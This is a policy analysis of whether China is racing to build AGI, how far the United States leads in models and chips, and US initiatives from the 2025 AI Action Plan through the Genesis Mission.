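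The National People's Congress approved the current five-year plan on March 12, 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) had already found a mention in a 2017 plan, but noted that China had not officially made AGI a national goal. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* also traced the phrase to 2017 and thought "general-purpose" was the better translation. According to the post, the five-year plan's mention of AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

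Whichever translation is right, the passage is only 12 Chinese characters long and is an instruction to officials to explore. It comes right after a list of technologies to encourage, including AI agents and robots. The State Council set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 but gave no date for AGI. This is some evidence that it hasn't planned around one, though a government might also keep such a date secret.

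The plan promises "extraordinary measures", according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). But the promise also covers quantum technology and other advanced fields, so it doesn't show how much effort China will put into AGI.

The government's demands on AI companies may be more revealing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) noted in April that Chinese leaders were pressing these companies to use domestic hardware. A government in a great hurry would let them train models on the best chips they could get, but accepting some delay now makes sense if it expects a contest lasting decades or a stricter American embargo. The pressure is therefore evidence against a sprint to AGI by 2027 or 2028, but not against a longer effort.

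There is less public evidence about China's armed forces. Janes, the defense publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, which involves AI, autonomous vehicles and networks. None of these requires AGI. Secret military research could be aimed at AGI, but public documents are weak evidence either way.

### Cities that want robots

City governments use the term "general AI" more freely. In May 2023, the city of Beijing issued measures to promote general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai published a list of "AGI innovation tasks". The first task on the list was to build computing facilities for training robots.

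Both examples come from *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which lists 17 official announcements and events between May 2023 and October 2025. Embodied AI learns by acting in the world through a robot or vehicle, or in a simulation. Many Chinese scientists think AGI will need this kind of experience because language models learn about the world only through people's descriptions of it.

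The city plans are more specific about industry than about AGI. Beijing wanted 10,000 embodied robots at work by 2027 and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the national government's annual work report in March 2025, and about ten provinces and cities reportedly included it, or intelligent robots, in theirs. A mayor who attracts robot companies gets jobs and tax revenue whether or not the robots lead to AGI, and loses nothing by calling them a step toward it.

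The best evidence in the list that officials connect robots with AGI is a technical standard that China's National Library of Standards issued in October 2024. It grades embodied AI by its abilities, and the highest grade is AGI. This shows that officials think of AGI as the final stage of a long process, though the standard, as Hannas and colleagues describe it, sets no date for reaching it.

### The simulated city in Wuhan

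*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) described a Chinese AGI effort that does not depend mainly on language models. The effort began in 2021, when an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for Wuhan's factories and laboratories. The following year, a group led by Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

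The simulator is a three-dimensional model of a society, with AI agents as its people. A researcher on the project claimed in March 2025 that it could simulate millions of agents and predict the long-term effects of different policies. The project's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor, also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks AI needs an environment to act in and values that motivate it to explore. His slogan is "small data, big tasks", roughly the opposite of training a model on the whole internet.

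Hannas and colleagues believe the AI is meant to help run the city and to learn from doing so until it becomes AGI. They expect the central government to extend the system to other cities if it shows promise. Their evidence, which comes from Chinese newspapers, official notices and the institutes' websites, shows what the researchers hope for and that the state supports them. In its 2025 funding guide, for example, the National Natural Science Foundation asked for research on realistic simulations of this kind.

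But these sources can't show that the simulator works, since institutes use their websites to promote their work. Zhu also said the simulator could monitor population flows and give early warning of social problems. A Chinese city government might well pay for those uses even if it had no interest in AGI.

Wuhan appears to have too little computing capacity to win a race to AGI soon by the American method. The city's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, in September 2024. If it trained a model for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, as Berg and Ho assume, it could complete a run of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table compares this with a run using all the computing capacity Wuhan expected to have in 2025, and with two real models from Luong's paper.

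| Training run | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan AI Computing Center, 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3% |
| Every computing center in Wuhan, 100 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 21% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Zhu's approach may not need so much computing. If it doesn't, the project's success depends on a scientific idea that nobody has yet shown to work, and more money from either government would not reliably make AGI arrive sooner.

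The later CSET study of robots also counted research papers. Chinese papers on embodied AI increased almost continuously from mid-2023, with a jump in the second quarter of 2025. But the field was still small. The 12 most productive institutions had a total of 199 papers from January 2022 to September 2025, even with jointly written papers counted more than once. Tsinghua University had the most, 43, or about one a month.

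Hannas and colleagues say that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI, and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) mentions more immediate problems that robots could help with, such as slow growth and an aging population, before saying that they could "in theory" help with AGI. Those problems would give China good reason to build robots even if its leaders had no interest in AGI.

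### Founders and chief executives

Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek describes itself on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as "dedicated to making AGI a reality", as cited by Hannas and colleagues. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive within our lifetimes. That range is too wide for a government to plan a crash program around.

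In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and predicted that AI systems would learn from constant contact with the real world until they could improve themselves, and that an early form of superintelligence would then emerge. Like Sam Altman, he sells computing services and gains if customers believe much more powerful AI is coming.

Other Chinese companies are more focused on applications. Luong quotes Baidu's chief executive as saying that Chinese companies probably can't match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, "but we are closer to the applications". That advantage would matter little if the first company to build AGI took the whole market, so Baidu probably doesn't expect that to happen.

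These men's ambitions are weak evidence of state policy. OpenAI made AGI its official goal years before anyone in Washington proposed a national project, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the US government was racing to build it. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund rather than a government ministry. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, so it could adopt their goal quickly. But it could also wait until 2028, after seeing what the companies had built, and their ambitions today don't show that it has already decided.

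Spending is more reliable evidence of China's aims than stated ambition. Luong cites an estimate that China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. Another estimate for China is as high as $98 billion. Even $98 billion is small for a country trying to reach AGI first by building larger models, although American export controls may have left Chinese companies with fewer chips to buy.

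### A quiet race or adoption first

Hannas and his CSET colleagues are the main proponents of the view that China is racing to build AGI. In their Wuhan study, they say AGI is the shared goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. Their best evidence is that state laboratories with AGI in their names receive public money and work on several approaches, including some modeled on the brain. Americans who watch only for large language models could miss the other approaches.

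Luong makes the most detailed case for the other view, that China puts adoption first. Her best evidence, besides the official targets, is that Chinese companies give their models away. A government that expected the first AGI to dominate the world would be very unlikely to let its leading laboratories publish their work for Americans to copy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise describes the five-year plan as a program for spreading practical AI through the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that claims of a Chinese race to AGI went well beyond the evidence, and that American talk of a race could help start one.

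Those who think China is racing can answer that a company that publishes its models now can still withhold later ones. OpenAI published GPT-2 but then withheld its best models. They can also point out that AI adoption in China has not gone especially well, although it is supposedly the country's priority. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, though its data on China were less reliable.

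In their study of robots, Hannas and colleagues say Chinese scientists and officials see no conflict between using AI and pursuing AGI, because they expect robots to become more intelligent by working. On this view, putting robots in factories serves both industrial policy and the pursuit of AGI.

Luong partly agrees. She notes that many Chinese researchers see the cycle she describes, in which factory data improves the next models, as a likely route to AGI. But her own example is far from a machine that can do research. AI inspection at a factory in Guangdong cut equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year.

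The two views conflict most clearly over scarce resources. A chip that is training the next model can't run current models for customers at the same time, so a government short of chips has to prioritize one use. Whatever China's leaders want, a policy of adoption won't get the country to AGI first if AGI comes from larger language models. Even if they only wanted better factories, it might do so if AGI comes from machines that learn by acting.

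The second possibility should worry Americans less if they expect AGI by 2027 or 2028. Robots have to learn in real time unless simulations can replace most of their physical experience, and Beijing's 10,000 robots would barely have started work by then. If AGI is 15 or 20 years away, Chinese factories would have time to collect far more data.

China could also be close behind the United States without trying to build AGI first. The commission's bulletin mentions accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai trained their models extensively on the outputs of other companies' models. If they did, an American national project might lead to AGI sooner in China as well as in the United States.

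### What would tell them apart

Some signs would fit one view much better than the other.

| Sign | If China is racing to AGI | If adoption comes first | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | A level of ability, with a deadline | Rates of use, with deadlines | Rates of use |
| Chips | Concentrated in one or a few training projects | Spread among many companies and regions | Many companies train models, under pressure to use domestic chips |
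| The best models | Secret | Published or sold widely | Most leading laboratories publish theirs |
| Data centers | Full, with sudden growth at a few sites | Spread out, some with room to spare | 20 to 30 percent in use in three regions with subsidized power |

The public evidence mostly fits the view that China is prioritizing AI adoption over a race to AGI. The idle data centers are especially hard to explain if the government is desperate for computing power, although their chips may be too old or too scattered for a large training run.

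China's published plans are the weakest evidence here, because a government with a secret AGI program would publish them too. Suppose an American official initially sees a 30 percent chance that China is secretly racing to build AGI. If China would publish plans about AI adoption with 80 percent probability if it were racing and 95 percent if it weren't, reading those plans should lower the official's estimate only to about 27 percent.

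Looking for something hard to hide, such as a single enormous, closed training site, would help more. Suppose the intelligence agencies would have a 50 percent chance of finding such a site if China were racing, and a 5 percent chance of mistaking something else for one if it weren't. Reporting a site would raise the official's estimate of the chance that China is racing from 30 to 81 percent, and finding nothing would lower it to 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a search for chips and electricity is more useful than another close reading of the five-year plan. Unlike Michael Kuiken's rule of always assuming a surprise, a search can also make the official less worried.

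A search would work badly for a project like Zhu's, which may not need an enormous site. The agencies would instead have to follow the researchers and test what their systems can do.

### A yearly report from the Pentagon

In March 2026, With Honor Action, an advocacy group that works with veterans in Congress, proposed adding an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military. With Honor Action (2026) asked members of the Senate Armed Services Committee to include the proposal in the defense bill for fiscal 2027.

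The Pentagon would have to name the most important Chinese organizations, researchers and data centers. It would have to explain how one might detect an AGI project from its electricity use, how well such methods work, and how the United States could disrupt the project. It would also have to cover the theft of American models and China's efforts to keep control of its own systems.

Such a report would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, but the draft assumes that the Chinese Communist Party has a strategy for developing or acquiring AGI. It would require the Pentagon to assess how effective that strategy is, but not whether it exists or when China might reach AGI. An analyst who thought China mainly wanted AI adoption would have to say so under another heading.

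A second proposal in the same letter would have the Pentagon study the value of running its own centralized, highly secure AGI project. It would also set up a team to keep a classified database of China's military AI programs, with estimates of when each would reach particular abilities. Those estimates could help the Pentagon decide whether its own project was worth starting if the team produced them before the study, but the draft doesn't require that order.

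The two proposals also define AGI differently. The proposal for the project defines it as AI that can match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains, including cyberattacks and research. The proposal for the report on China defines it as AI at human level in most economically valuable cognitive tasks, or any AI system that the defense secretary designates as AGI because it could substantially change the strategic balance. The secretary could therefore apply the label to a system for controlling drone swarms, which China's army plainly wants, and report progress toward AGI even if nobody in China were trying to build human-level AI.

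## How far ahead the United States is and what a lead of months is worth

Even if China isn't trying to reach AGI first, a Chinese company could get there soon after an American one, so the case for hurrying depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. American estimates of the lead changed abruptly after January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its first such model only four months earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for just $6 million, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

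The $6 million covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not earlier research and experiments. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the usual fall in prices. His company competes with DeepSeek and he wanted stricter chip controls, but he gave reasons that others could check. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, whose estimate is much harder to assess. The executive put the lead at "closer to three months" than the 18 that some in the industry claimed.

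Stanford's AI Index for 2025 contained evidence of both a large American lead and a small one. It counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China (Washington Times, 2025). But it also found that the best American chatbot's lead over the best Chinese one in user ratings had shrunk from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Users gave these ratings by comparing two anonymous answers and choosing the better one. Many of their questions were easy enough for either model to answer well, so a small gap in ratings could hide a large gap on difficult work.

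### Six or seven months

A more useful method is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's test scores. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure that Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited to Congress. That same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, guessed that the lag was about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. So R1 seems to have affected Americans' beliefs about their lead more than the lead itself.

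These estimates usually rely on release dates, which can mislead. If an American company tests a model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company waits only one month, the true lag is two months longer than it looks. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which makes a model look better than it is. Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open ones, which anyone can download, doesn't directly measure China's lag, because American companies publish some open models and Chinese companies can keep their best ones closed.

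The lag in one dangerous skill may also differ from the lag across dozens of tests. In a November 2026 joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP wrote that people could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. An American developer had reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

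Five months is close to six, so the example fits the general estimates better than the chairmen suggest. But Zhipu published its model, and the chairmen estimate that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Americans had five months to prepare for criminals using such a model, and for part of that time they may have assumed they had longer.

### The lead in chips

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei would probably produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, against about 6.9 million for the United States. That is roughly 1 to 2 percent of the US figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions meant to favor Huawei.

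Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. USCC's chapter on AI technology described the remaining gap as significant and credited it mainly to American export controls. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* lists the bottlenecks the commissioners found, including memory chips, chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's CUDA software. The commissioners also found that Chinese companies were remotely using Nvidia chips located in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this just before the commission published its report.

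The next table converts several estimates of the gap into time, assuming that computing power grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for large training runs.

| Estimate | American advantage | Equivalent months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, before tighter controls | 6 times | 16 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | 9 times | 19 |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | 16 times | 24 |
| Rhodium Group, lowest scenario for 2030 | 3 times | 10 |
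| Rhodium Group, highest scenario for 2030 | 17 times | 25 |

The 2030 scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* vary widely with how strictly the United States enforces its controls and how many chips China can make. The American advantage in 2027 is easier to predict, at 7 to 12 times. Advocates who expect AGI in 2027 can therefore count on a large lead in chips without having to forecast Chinese chip production, as they would for 2030.

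If computing power alone determined progress, China would be 16 to 24 months behind instead of six or seven. This conversion is rough, because neither country puts all its chips into one model. It also ignores that China might pool its chips while American companies stay separate. Parrack (2026) considers this objection in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Berg and Ho estimate that the largest American project has a fifth to a quarter of the country's AI computing power. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, that project would have only about twice as much as a pooled Chinese one. This is one of the better arguments for merging the American companies, although there is no public sign that China has merged its own.

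### Riding behind the leader

Copying probably explains much of the difference between the lag in chips and the lag in models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student learns what good answers look like, so its developer doesn't have to discover how to produce them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect unauthorized distillation, which breaks their terms of use.

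The two House chairmen concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" relies on capabilities extracted from American models. They cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. Their committees also received classified briefings and consulted American developers, who have a commercial interest in saying that their rivals copy them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen also worried about American data-labeling companies supplying training data to Chinese developers.

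Fraudulent accounts are good evidence that copying happened, but they don't show how much of China's progress came from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones. The second figure is necessarily a guess, because nobody can observe that scenario. The estimate also covers more than distillation, since followers can read research papers, hire well-informed people, steal secrets, and use methods that others have already shown to work.

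ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The follower has to face the wind to overtake, and a Chinese developer that depends on American models would similarly need its own discoveries to get ahead. It might make them, as AlphaGo did after learning from human players. American companies also copy from Chinese ones. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from China's Moonshot.

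Drafting, in which China copies American progress, weakens the case for a program that only speeds up that progress. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months, and China six and a half months later. If a crash program brings the American date forward by a year and China can still copy, China also gets AGI a year earlier, and the lead is still six and a half months. If the government instead stops the copying without changing the American date, the lead grows to about 13 or 14 months. No government could stop all copying, because companies have to show customers the answers they pay for. But better security could lengthen the American lead without making AGI arrive sooner.

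### Factors of two and four

Researchers often measure AI systems by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. A country four months behind the leader then has systems that can handle tasks half as long, and a country eight months behind has systems that can handle tasks a quarter as long. The table applies this to the point when the leader's best system can do a 40-hour task.

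| Lag | Leader's advantage | Longest task for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the unnamed executive) | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 20 hours |
| 6½ months (80,000 Hours) | 3 times | 13 hours |
| 8 months | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 13½ months (ChinaTalk, if China couldn't follow) | 10 times | 4 hours |
| 18 months (the claim the executive rejected) | 23 times | 1¾ hours |
| 24 months (the lead Aschenbrenner wanted) | 64 times | 38 minutes |

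A factor of two or three in task length doesn't look decisive. The follower could have people divide a 40-hour task into shorter ones, or let its system make more attempts. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why people who expect this give so little attention to manufacturing, energy and logistics, which an army still needs however good its planning software is.

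The advantage matters most when a particular task is dangerous. If breaking into a bank's network takes 40 hours of work, the leader can attempt it months before the follower and use those months to help banks find and repair their weaknesses. This use of a short lead is valuable but defensive, and it works only if the banks act in time. Weaker models can also do harm. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

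### When AI does the research

A lead of months is worth more if the leader's systems take over AI research. With a four-month lag, the leader has four months of faster progress before the follower can automate its own research. If progress doubles in speed, task length doubles every two months instead of every four, and the leader's advantage grows from a factor of two to a factor of four. If progress is three times as fast, the advantage grows to a factor of eight, and if it is ten times as fast, to a factor of about a thousand.

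Nobody knows which speed is realistic, and a thousandfold increase in task length might be impossible without more chips. Goujon and Reynolds, who wrote the Rhodium study, think the fundamental question about export controls is whether fully automated research would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. If automation only doubled the speed of progress, a four-month lead would be worth as much as an eight-month lead is today, which is useful but far from domination.

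Automation could also lengthen the lag itself. Parrack points out that a country with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments at the same time, so the American advantage in computing would matter more. A company could keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling access to them, leaving competitors fewer answers to copy.

Theft could undo much of this lead. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them has the model itself. A four-month lag would disappear that day. The thief would still have fewer chips, so if the leader could run 900,000 automated researchers, a country with a ninth of its computing power could run 100,000, but that might be enough to start its own acceleration. Stolen weights would be more useful then than at any earlier time, because the model could help to build its successor. A crash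 program that reached automated research sooner but left the laboratories easy to steal from might give China the same start.

### Every month counts

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued for speed by saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If a rival is six months behind and the winner will dominate, any delay is dangerous. A government that accepts this has a reason to fund a crash program, but also to avoid any reorganization that would take longer than six months.

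Others use the same short lead to argue for an agreement with China. Aschenbrenner's six-month safety pause would use up almost all of a six-and-a-half-month lead, but the United States would keep its lead if both countries paused. Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 that they would be willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese companies agreed to do the same.

By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. ChinaTalk thinks the United States could do some of this alone. If American companies tested their models for an extra six months before releasing them, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the lead might hardly change, provided the American companies kept improving their models in private. If they stopped development, Chinese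 developers could still copy all the existing American models and could soon catch up. ChinaTalk expects limits on the computing power that American companies use to reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

An agreement would need some way for each side to check on the other. In an October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly with each other after an AI disaster kills many people. But he warned that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. If the United States leads by six and a half months, secret work could put China ahead before a year-long pause ended.

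## From the AI Action Plan to the Genesis Mission, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, the White House asked companies and the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. Two leading AI developers replied in March with claims about how close advanced AI was, so officials could adopt a predicted arrival date.

### Late 2026 or 2027

Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" would arrive during Trump's term and could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The term referred to systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. This standard is stricter than the one for AGI because few people could win a Nobel Prize, but looser because it covers most disciplines instead of nearly every cognitive task.

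Anthropic's two statements about the date differ in strength. Arrival during Trump's term allows until January 2029. "As soon as" gives only the earliest likely date, so someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 could agree that it might come as soon as 2027. In a summary on its website, Anthropic went further, saying it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" and citing Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay. But in that essay, published five months earlier, Amodei had written that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission supported the date only by citing "current research trajectories" and the same essay.

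Anthropic projected that by 2027 developers would need about 5 gigawatts of power to train a single leading model, and it suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. Meeting the target by the end of 2027 would have required adding about 1.5 gigawatts a month. At that rate, the country would have added 0.6 gigawatts every 12 days, which is as much as Stargate had running fifteen months after its launch.

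If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, most of this electric power would come too late to help create it. But Anthropic also set the target because it worried that developers would move to countries offering cheap energy, where their models would be easier to steal, a concern that didn't depend on when powerful AI arrived.

Anthropic wanted officials to test models for dangerous abilities, tighten controls on chip exports, help companies protect their models from theft, and use more AI themselves, but it did not ask for a government AGI project. An early date matters most for testing and security, because the government would have had less than two years to hire the specialists and build the secure computers they require.

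A week later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the American AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. His opening letter gives no date for AGI. The 2030 date comes from China's State Council, which in 2017 set out an ambition to lead the world in AI by then but did not make AGI a goal. Mentioning AGI and 2030 in the same sentence makes 2030 look like the deadline in a race to AGI.

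Lehane also described three trends. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the time computers take to beat people on a new test has fallen from 20 years to one or two. Under the first trend, each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before, and the second helps explain how companies could keep paying. None of the trends shows how many steps remain before AGI, so OpenAI didn't supply the kind of formula that Levin and Maas had looked for in 2020.

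Much of what Lehane wanted would help OpenAI no matter when AGI arrived. He counted 781 AI bills introduced that year and asked for relief from state laws. He also asked for protection of developers' ability to train models on copyrighted work.

### A race with no finishing line

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. In its opening statement, Trump argued that competitors were racing to exploit AI and that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". Neither man mentioned AGI or gave a year, and both based their case on competition. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) likewise described the plan's focus as American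 supremacy in a race with China.

A country that has to maintain its dominance always has a reason to hurry, because the competition never ends. This argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on a forecast that could turn out wrong. It is also a poor guide to when to start a crash program, since the reason for urgency is the same every year.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own. It welcomed faster permits for data centers and power, wider use of AI in government, and stronger safety testing, but still called for strict export controls and transparency rules. A company that expected powerful AI within two years and officials who talked about dominance were able to agree on much of the plan because most of these measures are useful on any timeline.

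### A committee to study AGI

Congress came closer to asking when AGI would arrive. A week after the Action Plan, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress included a version in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The act renamed the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but kept AGI among its subjects.

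*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the armed services send their second-ranking officer. The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish all of the report except a classified annex. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

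Two of its duties bear on the case for a national project:

- It must analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. The list includes today's leading models, AI agents, chips modeled on the brain, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change.
- It must assess what adversaries are doing with AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI.

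The word "any" leaves open whether China is trying to build AGI. The congressional commission of 2024 did not address that question, and With Honor Action's draft for the following year's defense bill assumed the answer. The range of technologies is also wide enough to cover projects like the one in Wuhan. The other duties include setting policy for the use of such systems, keeping humans able to override them, and estimating the money and people the Pentagon will need.

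Congress did not define AGI in this section, which is its main weakness. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM instead. Readers of the committee's report might therefore mistake its choice of definition for a finding about timing. Congress also didn't require probabilities, although several horizons are better than a single year. The schedule is slow too, and if Anthropic's earliest date had been right, the report would have reached Congress after powerful AI arrived. But a committee costs very little, and its forecast could still be useful to a government deciding in 2027 whether to start a larger effort.

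### A Manhattan Project for science

Trump made the comparison to the Manhattan Project official on November 24, 2025, when *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The document begins with a race for dominance in AI, but the program's purpose is to use AI to speed up science.

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission. Trump told the department to build a platform that joins its supercomputers with government data, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. Hendrix (2025) pointed out in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that the Action Plan had already promised the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. The Manhattan Project was a natural comparison for the department,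 which traces its national laboratories to that wartime program.

Trump set deadlines counted in days from the order. The last column of the table lists what officials or news outlets had reported by late November 2026.

| Deadline | Date | Task | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges in science and technology | 33 challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing available from government and industry | Companies had pledged computing and access to models |
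| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | Hundreds of datasets ready for AI, with much work left |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction | Some instruments still needed upgrades |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge | The department had unveiled the platform and promised research teams access |
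| One year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president | The department had published a letter on its first year |

The department has made progress on most of these tasks, but the reports don't establish that it met each deadline. The timetable would also be hard to break, because three of the first four tasks are lists, plans or reviews, and Trump asked the energy secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by day 270, if money was available. Unlike DARPA in 1983, the department can keep to its timetable whatever happens in AI research.

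The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The goal isn't in the order, but the Department of Energy promised it the same day in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Productivity would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year to double in ten years. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said in November 2026 that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that the aim is to double what it gets for the money.

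It will be hard to tell whether the country has met this goal. Trump asked for yearly reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. But AI can help people write twice as many papers without making twice as many discoveries, so publication counts could overstate progress.

### Whether the mission needs an AGI date

The case for the Genesis Mission assumes only that AI will keep getting more useful to scientists, or even that today's AI is useful enough. The projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a detailed computer simulation of an experimental fusion device, a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, and better ways to extract rare-earth elements. All of these would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. None of them aims to build AGI, and "Super Intelligence"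 in the title is the administration's new name for AI.

The goal of doubling productivity by 2035 may not show what officials believe about timing. It could look unambitious to someone who expected a data center full of Nobel-level researchers in 2027, but Gil himself has predicted much larger gains. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that he foresees research going a hundred times faster.

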